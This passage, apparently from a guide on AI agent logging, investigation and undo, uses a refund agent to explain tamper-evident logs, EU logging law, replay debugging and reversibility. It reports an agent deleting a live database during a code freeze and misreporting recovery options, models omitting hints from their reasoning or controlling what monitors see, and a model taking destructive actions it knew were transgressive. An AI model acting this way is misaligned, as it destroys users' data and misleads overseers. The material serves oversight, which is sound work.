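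The entry also shows that the policy search returned last year's refund page, an error that did no harm this time. If that page allowed 60 days, the agent will eventually tell a customer on day 45 that she qualifies for a refund, and the refund tool will then reject the payment. Someone who read only the agent's final answers wouldn't discover the error until she complained.

An agent's final answer can also be false. Operator misreported the cost of Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, so a log of its messages would have contained the wrong figure.

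### Who writes it

The scaffold should write the log, because it already handles every context, output and tool call. If the agent writes its own log, the entries are generated text like the rest of its output, and they can be incomplete or wrong. The agent also shouldn't hold any credential that lets it edit or delete entries.

The timing of the scaffold's records also matters. If it records a refund only after the payment succeeds, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no entry. It is safer to record the intended action first and the result afterwards. An employee who sees an entry without a result then knows to check with the payment service before anyone tries again.

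The scaffold can't record the individual steps of a script the agent has written, so it would have logged the whole September deletion as a single command. The systems the agent acts on therefore need their own logs. Each night, the shop can compare its payment provider's list of refunds with the agent's log, and any refund without a matching entry bypassed the refund tool.

### Revealing changes to the log

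Somebody embarrassed by a mistake might alter an old entry. Linked fingerprints make that visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the log computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text *and* the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, \text{entry}_i)$$

A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount of the refund or credit, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

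| Entry | Amount | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes $180 to $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 060 | 060 |
| 2 | $180 | 600 | 438 |
| 3 | $45 | 245 | 111 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third fingerprint and every one after it. With the toy rule, anyone could find another amount that gives the same fingerprint, but with a real hash function it isn't feasible to find a different text that does.

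This doesn't stop a person who controls the whole log, since they can alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as an outside auditor. If the shop does this every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. The fingerprints also can't reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was wrong from the start.

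### Joining the entries of several agents

In the earlier example of three agents, the second and third relied on the first one's unchecked note, "damage confirmed". Each agent's log would look fine on its own, so an investigator would have to trace the note from the third agent back to the customer's message to find the mistake.

The records of a case need a shared identifier, which every agent passes on, and a link from each entry to the one that caused it. Timestamps alone are unreliable, because the clocks of different machines can disagree by more than the time between two steps. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, recommends putting the conversation's identifier on every operation that an agent's action triggers, including those in databases and other ordinary systems. The advice is partly meant to sell its product, but it is sound, because the cause of a failure often lies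 outside the model.

Hsu and colleagues add that the record for a group of agents should include who may delegate what to whom, and how credentials pass between them. Without these details, the shop might learn that the third agent canceled a supplier's order but not whose authority it used.

### Storage, retention and personal data

Saving the full context at every step looks expensive because each context repeats the one before it. If a run opens with $c$ tokens and each step adds $a$ more, full copies for $K$ steps take

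$$Kc + a\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 6,000 tokens at the start and 500 per step, a ten-step run takes 82,500 tokens, or about 330 kilobytes at four bytes each. At 1,000 cases a day, the shop would store about 10 gigabytes a month, which costs very little. A 100-step run takes about 3.1 million tokens. There it pays to save each piece of text once and have later entries refer to it, which brings the total down to 55,500.

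If the log saves only the additions to the context, it also has to keep any summary that replaces a long conversation, exactly as the model received it. Otherwise, an investigator who reassembles the context from its pieces will find the supervisor's instruction in it, even though the model never received that instruction.

Personal data is a harder problem than storage. The log holds customers' names, addresses and complaints, sometimes including details they would never want an engineer to read. Card numbers and passwords shouldn't be logged at all. Blanking out every name would hide cases where the agent confused two customers, because both would appear as "[NAME]". Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code keeps them distinct.

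Removing an entry from the log breaks the chain of linked fingerprints, so the shop can store personal text separately and put only its fingerprint in the log. It can then delete the text later without breaking the chain. A phone number is short enough that someone could recover it from its fingerprint by trying every possible number, so the shop should add a long random string before computing the fingerprint, and delete that string along with the text.

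How long to keep records depends on how much later someone may need to check them. Customers and their banks may dispute a payment months afterwards, so the shop could reasonably start by keeping full entries for six months, and keep a less detailed record of payments for as long as tax law requires. Routine deletion has to stop for any run under investigation.

### OpenTelemetry and the ISO draft

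If every company invents its own format, neither auditors nor software can compare logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how programs record their operations, has conventions for model calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give each recorded operation, called a span, a set of named fields:

| Requirement | Fields |
|---|---|
| Always | Type of operation, provider |
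| When available or applicable | Model requested, conversation identifier, seed, type of error |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, top-k and top-p, token counts, why the model stopped |
| Only if the operator switches it on | Messages sent to the model, its outputs, standing instructions, list of tools |

So a shop that installed such software and changed nothing would know the temperature setting of every call but not which refund policy the model had received. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, also gave the size of the data as a reason to let operators turn the capture off. Leaving messages out by default is sensible for monitoring speed and cost, but they are the most important item for reconstructing a run. The fields for a model call also don't cover an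 employee's approval or an order's balance, so the shop would have to add its own.

The conventions may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them as of 21 August.

An international standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, while a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. The German standards body DIN dates the international standard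 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still labels the German version a final draft.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are either safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. An agent that decides who qualifies for public benefits is high-risk, but the shop's refund agent almost certainly isn't. Data protection law still applies to the refund agent's log.

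Three articles deal with logs:

- *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its release and while in use.
- Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
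- *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system.

Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention contexts, tool calls or stated reasoning. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, suggests logging each input and its surrounding details, which would serve all of the article's purposes. But a company could plausibly comply by logging much less than the entry for order A181 contains, at least until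 the standards define which events are "relevant".

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the three articles, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change their wording. Older guides, including the page for Article 19, still give 2 August 2026 as the start date.

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply |
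|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by then | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

For agents, a lot may depend on whether a new model behind the same tools counts as a significant change of design.

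The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it needs to assess whether they comply. The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An order could require these companies to keep records well beyond the six-month minimum.

### Who gets to see what

The operator's full log is far too detailed, and too full of other people's data, to show to everyone with an interest in it. The shop could divide access like this:

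| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The shop's investigators | Full entries for the runs they are examining, with a record of who opened them |
| The customer | That an AI agent handled the case, what it decided, the facts it relied on and how to object |
| An auditor or regulator | Full entries for a sample they choose themselves, with the fingerprints to check them |
| The public | Numbers of refunds, refusals and overturned decisions, and reports of serious incidents |

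The auditor has to choose which runs to sample, because a company will tend to pick good ones. EU law will require deployers to tell people, including customers, when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them, but being told this does not let them see the log.

The public has the least information about what agents do. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. Even complete disclosure would cover only tests. A customer still couldn't learn how often a particular shop's agent refuses valid claims, because only the shop has those numbers.

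### Surveillance, secrets and unread logs

A log this detailed can also be used to watch people. The entry for A181 shows that D. Marsh took 27 minutes to respond. A manager could use such times to rank employees by speed, which would push them to approve without looking. But the shop needs the same times to notice when somebody approves everything within two seconds. Under the draft by Hsu and colleagues, a bank can't claim that people control its agent if the approval logs show that they accept reflexively.

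The best compromise is probably to study the times for the whole team and open an individual's record only when investigating a specific payment. EU law is another reason for restraint, because an AI system that used the log to evaluate employees could itself be high-risk under Annex III, which covers the management of workers.

Companies also object that their logs contain trade secrets, such as the wording of their instructions or the signs that make them suspect fraud. A customer who learned that the shop never asks for a photo below $50 could exploit this. That is a fair reason to keep full logs from the public, but a poor reason to refuse an auditor bound to confidentiality. The 2026 regulation similarly lets the AI Office use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and requires it to publish its decisions on violations while taking companies' confidential information into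 account. Trade secrets also don't justify telling a customer nothing, since "our records show delivery 45 days ago" reveals no secret and lets her correct a wrong date.

Hardly anyone will read the logs from beginning to end, but software can do most of the reading. Anthropic searched more transcripts for further security incidents than any team of people could have read, and it could do so only because it had kept them. The shop's program could flag refunds without a matching entry, payments that needed more than one attempt, and any use of an out-of-date policy page. Each week, an employee could read the flagged runs in full. The employee could also read 20 runs chosen at random, to look for problems the program wasn't written to find.

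## Explaining a surprising run from its record

Sooner or later, the shop's weekly reading will turn up a run that nobody can explain. The log shows what happened, but a 40-step run has 40 places where the trouble could have started, and the step that looks worst is often only a consequence of an earlier one. An investigator can narrow it down in this order:

1. Preserve the record. Stop routine deletion for that run, copy the log, and note which model version answered, because the provider may withdraw it.
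2. Build a timeline from the log and from the systems the agent acted on.
3. Find or make a normal run for comparison, on a request as similar as possible and with the same release of the agent.
4. Read the two runs side by side and mark the first step at which they differ.
5. Name the layer where the difference entered: the random draw, the server, the context, the scaffold or the tools.
6. Replay the run from just before that step, using the recorded tool results and harmless stand-ins for any tool that pays, sends or deletes.
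7. Change one thing and replay again, many times each way.

The replays are still needed after step 4, even though there is usually a plausible explanation by then. Two runs can differ in many places that had no effect on the result, and only the replays can show which difference mattered. Anthropic used this method on a security incident, restarting Claude Mythos 5 from partway through with edited evidence.

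### A refund on the wrong order

Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked, but gives no order number. She has two recent orders, a $60 kettle (A204) and an $85 toaster (A207). The agent refunds the toaster. The refund tool allows it because the toaster is hers, arrived within 30 days and cost less than $100.

No earlier customer sent quite the same message, so the investigator makes a normal run by sending this customer's message through a test copy of the agent, with the order database as it was that day.

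| | Surprising run | Normal run |
|---|---|---|
| First tool call | Look up orders by her email address | The same |
| Result | Toaster A207, then kettle A204 | The same |
| Stated reasoning | "Her order is A207, delivered 3 days ago. Refund in full." | "The kettle is A204, delivered 6 days ago. Refund in full." |
| Second tool call | Refund $85 on A207 | Refund $60 on A204 |

The runs first differ in the reasoning before the second tool call. Up to that point the contexts match word for word, the model version is the same and the temperature is 1, so the difference most likely comes from the random draw. Hydari and Iqbal advise separating the source of a variation from its form and its consequences. Here the likely source is the random draw, the form is a different order number in a tool call, and the consequence is $85 paid for a working toaster.

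The draw explains why this run went wrong and the other didn't, but not why the toaster had a realistic chance at all, which is the part the shop can fix. The investigator suspects the description of the lookup tool, which reads "Finds the customer's order by number or email address." But a search by email returns all the customer's recent orders, newest first. A model that takes the description literally could treat the first order in the list as the only one that matters.

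To test this, the investigator freezes the run just before the second output. On a server that gives repeatable results, one replay with the original seed should reproduce the mistake. If it doesn't, something is probably missing from the record. The investigator then runs 50 replays with new seeds, stopping each one as soon as the agent proposes a refund. The agent picks the toaster in 4 of them.

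That 8% is the error rate from this frozen state, not the agent's overall error rate. If one in 40 of the shop's 2,000 monthly refunds involves an email search that returns two recent orders, the shop has about 50 such cases a month and should expect roughly four wrong refunds from this cause.

The investigator rewrites the description to read "Returns all of a customer's recent orders, newest first. Match the item before using an order number." and leaves the rest of the frozen context unchanged. In 50 more replays, the agent never picks the toaster.

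### Four in 50 against none in 50

This is still weak evidence that changing the description fixed the problem. Four recurrences in 50 replays are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19% (a 95% interval). If the true rate was 2%, the old description would also produce 50 clean replays 36% of the time.

Fisher's exact test takes that uncertainty into account. It assumes that the new description made no difference, so the four mistakes could have fallen anywhere among the 100 replays, and asks how often they would all land in the same half:

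$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{50}{4}}{\binom{100}{4}} \approx 0.12$$

The 2 accounts for the equally likely case in which all four landed in the other half. A split this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight, well above the usual 5% threshold. Even a split of five recurrences to none would have a probability of 5.6%, just above the threshold.

If the same rates held up in a larger test, the evidence would soon become convincing:

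| Replays of each version | Wrong refunds, old description | Wrong refunds, new description | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 75 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 8 | 0 | 0.007 |

The original test was too small. If the mistake's true rate was 8% and the rewrite eliminated it, 50 replays of each version had only about a 21% chance of giving a result below the 5% threshold. With 100 replays of each, the chance rises to about 82%. Confirming a partial improvement takes many more replays, about 550 of each version for a drop from 8% to 4%.

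The investigator should choose the number of replays in advance. Someone who adds ten replays at a time and stops at the first significant result will get false positives far more than 5% of the time.

The shop can correct the description now despite the weak evidence, because the description was inaccurate anyway and is easy to fix. The weakness matters if somebody wants to use the evidence to close the case or raise the $100 limit. The shop should also run the new version from the start of the conversation, because a different description might change the first tool call, which the frozen replays can't show.

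### Finding the decisive step in a long run

The toaster run had two tool calls. In a run with 150 steps, the investigator first has to decide where to freeze it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label them, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

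They then asked language models to find the same steps. They either gave a model the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

Newer models do better on that benchmark, but longer runs remain hard. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that five existing methods running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent model, find the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When failures. On their own collection of 1,140 failed runs, which average 156 steps, the same methods find it in 3% to 13%. The collections also differ in their tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

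The paper's own method summarizes the log in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each mistake was already present in an earlier instruction. It finds the exact step where the mistake occurred in 24.1% of cases and gets within five steps of it in 37.4%. It names the responsible role in 51.1% of cases, but always guessing the most common role for each type of task would score 40.3%.

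One of their examples shows why the original mistake is hard to find. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as though they covered two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the hotel total. Anyone reading backwards from the bad budget would find several steps that looked careful, and a repair that worked, before reaching the original mistake.

People often disagree on the answer too. When two annotators labeled the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, so the agreement rate isn't an upper limit on software's accuracy. But it suggests that many long runs have no single step that every competent reader would pick.

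Shorter runs are easier to explain. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measures agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 on 400 failed runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service test whose runs averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on 86 coding runs that averaged 120 steps. The shop's cases look much more like the customer-service runs, so an employee who carefully reads the record of a failed refund will probably find the right step.

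For longer runs, the sensible use of a model is to suggest several candidate steps, which the investigator then tests. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that model judges can be unreliable on long runs and that human labels are expensive and often ambiguous. Replays avoid some of this, because they measure the effect of a step instead of asking for an opinion about it:

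$$\text{effect of a step} = P(\text{success if corrected}) - P(\text{success if left alone})$$

If no step stands out as the likely cause, the investigator can look for it with a binary search, restarting the run 20 times from its midpoint. If the run nearly always fails from there, the damage came earlier, and if it usually succeeds, the damage came later. The investigator then repeats the test on the half that contains the damage. Eight rounds, or 160 replays, are enough to search 156 steps. This method needs a saved copy of the environment at each restart point, and it can mislead if the agent got into trouble, recovered and got into trouble again.

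### Reasons written before and after an action

The stated reasoning in the toaster run, "Her order is A207", was a useful clue because the model wrote it before the tool call, so those words could have influenced which order it chose.

An explanation that somebody requests after a run can't have influenced the run. The model generates it from the transcript, the question and whatever it learned in training about how people explain their mistakes. If someone asks why it refunded the toaster, the agent might say, as an employee might, that it was rushing and failed to double-check, but the log contains nothing that corresponds to rushing. The explanation can still remind an investigator of a step worth checking.

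Even reasoning written beforehand can leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favored answer C, and others were suspicious, such as a note that appeared to contain improperly obtained answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether it had mentioned the hint in its reasoning, adjusting for switches that would have happened by chance.

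When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its explanation mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was about 39%. The explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

If the agent's reasoning mentions last year's refund page, that page is a good lead for an investigator, but the page may still have determined the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The models and questions are old now, and using a hint on a multiple-choice question is very different from deciding a refund, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the shop's agent.

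Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each with its own test. All three can be adapted to the toaster case:

| What may be wrong | How to test it on the frozen run |
|---|---|
| The model had already settled on an answer, and the reasoning only justifies it | Swap the order of the two items in the lookup result. If the choice of order changes but the reasoning never mentions position, the reasoning left out the cause. |
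| The model needs to write something before it answers, but the words don't reflect the calculation | Change "Her order is A207" to "Her order is A204" and let the model continue. If it still refunds A207, that sentence wasn't what decided the refund. |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the wording was doing some of the work. |

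These need many replays too, for the same reason. Editing the reasoning also requires access to its full text, which a team using a hosted model may not have.

### How readable current models' reasoning is

Despite the hint results, many researchers consider written reasoning too useful to lose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere, makes the case for keeping it. On a hard task, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, because it can do only so much calculation before each token. A plan that needs many steps will therefore tend to show up in the text. The hint experiments don't contradict this, because following a hint takes hardly any working out.

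They also call the opportunity fragile. Training that punishes a model for revealing bad intentions may teach it to stop writing them down, and new designs may let models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. They want developers to measure how readable a model's reasoning is and consider this before training or releasing a model.

The newest measurements suggest the worry was justified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, a monitor model had to answer a question about what the tested model had done, such as whether a hint had affected its answer. The monitor saw only the tested model's reasoning, only its actions, or everything.

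When the monitor could read only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote little or none. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but it persisted in one set of health questions. There, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical argument. This repeats the 2025 hint result on a far more capable model.

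Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about something other than the history question it was answering. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer.

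The user supplied these rules, so the result shows an ability rather than a habit. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning on a hard problem inside unrelated text, which fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues. The history question needed more recall than reasoning. A refund decision is also easy for a current model, and written reasoning is least dependable on easy tasks.

Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's past models but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, and none of the three publishes full faithfulness results, so a buyer can't use these reports to rank their models.

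The shop could use a higher reasoning setting for difficult cases, which may give investigators more to work with later. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when models reasoned at greater length. The shop would have to choose the setting before the surprising run, because replaying the run with a different setting changes what the investigator is trying to explain.

### The Replit deletion

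In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr says this erased 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the warnings were only text in the agent's context, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The development and live versions of the app also shared a database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized.

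The agent gave two different accounts of what happened. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the earlier one, in which the agent wrote that "now the database appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. Later it wrote, "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked". Programmers commonly use that command to make a database's structure match their code. The agent admitted running it when Lemkin pushed for an answer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

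The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, because it had destroyed every version of the database. He did get it back, but accounts differ on how. LatestLY reproduces his post of 18 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback covered database changes.

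Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central facts two days after Lemkin's post. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

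Each of the agent's statements needs a different check. The log can show whether it ran the command. The platform's documentation could have shown within minutes whether a rollback was possible. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, describes the episode as an attempt to conceal the deletion, but it also reports that the agent had no access to the documentation about backups, which makes ignorance at least as likely an explanation as a lie. Either way, Lemkin might never have tried to recover the data if he had believed the agent's statement about the rollback. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged it.

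The agent's claim that it "panicked" is the hardest to check and explains the least. A better way to find out what happened is to replay the run on a copy of the system. An investigator could restart it just before the command, 50 times with the empty query results that reportedly preceded the command and 50 times with normal results. If the agent ran the command mostly after empty results, those results would be part of the cause.

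### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations instead of its text, so in principle it could show what the stated reasoning leaves out. Developers already use it this way. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes reasoned about being graded without writing that reasoning down.

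Findings like these can rule out an innocent explanation, such as that nothing inside the model marked the action as off-limits, but they don't establish why the model took it. To find that out, researchers would have to suppress the internal signal, rerun the model and see whether its behavior changed. This is the same method as rewriting the tool description, but applied inside the model.

Interpretability currently adds almost nothing for the shop. It requires access to the model's internals, which hosted services don't normally give their customers, and specialists who can read them. A team that runs an open-weight model could try it, but for a wrong refund the replays would take less work and would test a fix directly. Token probabilities are more useful to an investigator, if the service returns them. In the toaster run, they could show whether A207 was a remote possibility or nearly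 tied with A204 when the model chose between them.

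## Undoing an agent's actions

Rewriting a misleading tool description may prevent the next toaster refund, but it doesn't recover the $85 already paid out. Whether the shop can reverse an action depends on the kind of action. Version control can restore a file to exactly its earlier state. The shop can't erase a payment, but a second payment can offset it. If the agent has emailed one customer's address to another, the shop can't undo the disclosure.

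### What counts as reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. Whoever undoes the action must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A store credit fails the last condition once the customer reads about it. Canceling the credit then corrects the balance but leaves the customer disappointed.

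Their five classes fit the refund agent like this:

| Class | Meaning | Examples in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Look up an order, read the refund policy |
| Restorable | The exact earlier state can return | Edit an internal case note, put a case in the queue |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Issue a store credit that the customer hasn't spent |
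| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Refund money to a card, since a new charge needs the customer's consent |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Email one customer's address to another |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the setup as well as the action. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor.

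People also disagree about the labels. Waghmare and Sufi publish draft labels for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new labels matched the draft, and most of the other 73 were more severe than the draft. The shop should therefore test whether it can reverse an action before it relies on a label.

### Snapshots and database transactions

A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment. To undo later changes, an operator replaces the current state with the recorded one. Many file systems can take a snapshot without copying the whole disk, because they keep the old version of a block of data only when something changes it.

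If the shop takes a snapshot of its order database at 2 a.m. and the agent damages the database at 5 p.m., restoring the snapshot discards 15 hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss. The database logs every change, so the operator can restore the snapshot and then replay the log up to 4:59 p.m. Someone still has to re-enter any valid orders that came in after 4:59. Restoring the wrong snapshot can also be hard to correct. At the hosting company Railway, restoring a backup removes all newer ones.

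A snapshot can miss some of an agent's changes. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 15 trials of scripted agent failures, tried different ways to undo the damage and checked whether the task could continue. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, mainly because it ignores files that nobody has told Git to track, and the task could not continue in any trial. Resetting the tracked files and deleting the untracked ones worked in 12 trials. It failed where the agent had changed file permissions, which Git did not restore. With their own system, also called Cordon, the task could continue in all 15 trials.

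A database transaction makes several changes take effect together or not at all. The program opens the transaction, makes changes that other users can't yet see, and then either commits them or rolls them back. If the program crashes after marking an order as returned but before updating the stock count, the database discards the change to the order.

Rollback only works before the commit. One database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed every update before it reported back to the agent, so a rollback command sent afterwards had nothing to undo. A transaction in the shop's database also can't include a card payment, because the payment happens on another company's computers.

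### Soft deletion, staging and delay

With soft deletion, a program marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate job erases it later, perhaps after 30 days. Until then, an employee can restore the record by removing the mark. Soft deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites the record or finds another command that erases data immediately.

Staging keeps the agent's changes away from the live system until something has checked them. In Cordon it works in three steps:

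1. The agent changes a private copy of the files. Messages, payments and other outward actions go into a waiting list called an outbox.
2. Cordon checks all the changes and waiting actions together, including which earlier results each one drew on.
3. If they pass, Cordon applies the changes and releases the outbox. If they fail, it discards everything.

In the toaster case, a check at the second step could compare the customer's complaint about a kettle with the waiting refund for a toaster. But the agent gets no real replies to staged actions, so it might draft an email promising the money before anyone discovers that the payment service will reject the card. Once Cordon has released an action, it can only keep the records someone would need to make up for that action.

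Delaying the action is simpler. The agent could email the customer that the shop will refund her $85 for the toaster at noon tomorrow. If she replies that the kettle broke instead, an employee can cancel the refund before any money moves. But correct refunds also arrive a day late, and mistaken ones still go through if nobody reads the message in time.

### A refund that fails at the fourth step

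When a procedure crosses several companies' systems, no single transaction can cover it. The usual solution is a saga, a method from database research that *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. The designer pairs every step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose the agent again chooses the toaster, and the last step in the shop's procedure is to claim the cost from the supplier. The supplier's system rejects the claim because the attached complaint describes a kettle.

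| Step | What the agent did | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marked toaster order A207 as returned | Restore the earlier status | Only the log entries |
| 2 | Refunded $85 | Charge $85, if the customer agrees | Two extra lines on her card statement, and any fees |
| 3 | Emailed her that $85 was on its way | Email a correction | She has read the first email |
| 4 | Claimed $85 from the supplier | None, because the claim failed | The supplier has a copy of her complaint |

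The correction goes out first, so the customer hears about the new charge before she sees it. The order status changes last. If it changed first and the charge then failed, the database would show an ordinary paid order while the customer still had the $85.

An exact reversal may not be the best repair. The shop owes this customer $60 for her kettle, so an employee might let her keep the $85 and write off the other $25.

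The saga also depends on the software knowing which steps took effect. If the supplier had accepted the claim but its reply had been lost, step 4 would have looked like a failure, and trying again would have created a second claim. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 business workflows. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of fault-free runs. When the reply to a successful action went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With simple retries, 53% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second payment.

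Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With simple retries, they recovered in 21.5% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognize repeated requests, the recovery rate rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared. This is strong evidence that the fix belongs mostly in the services, at least for this kind of fault, although 12 workflows is a small sample.

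Failures partway through a change were much harder to recover from. On four workflows that could stop half-finished, neither retries nor keys that identify repeated requests produced any recoveries. Checking the current state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26%, but all of the recoveries came from one workflow.

### Changes that came afterwards

Undoing an agent's mistake can erase work done since. In another test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

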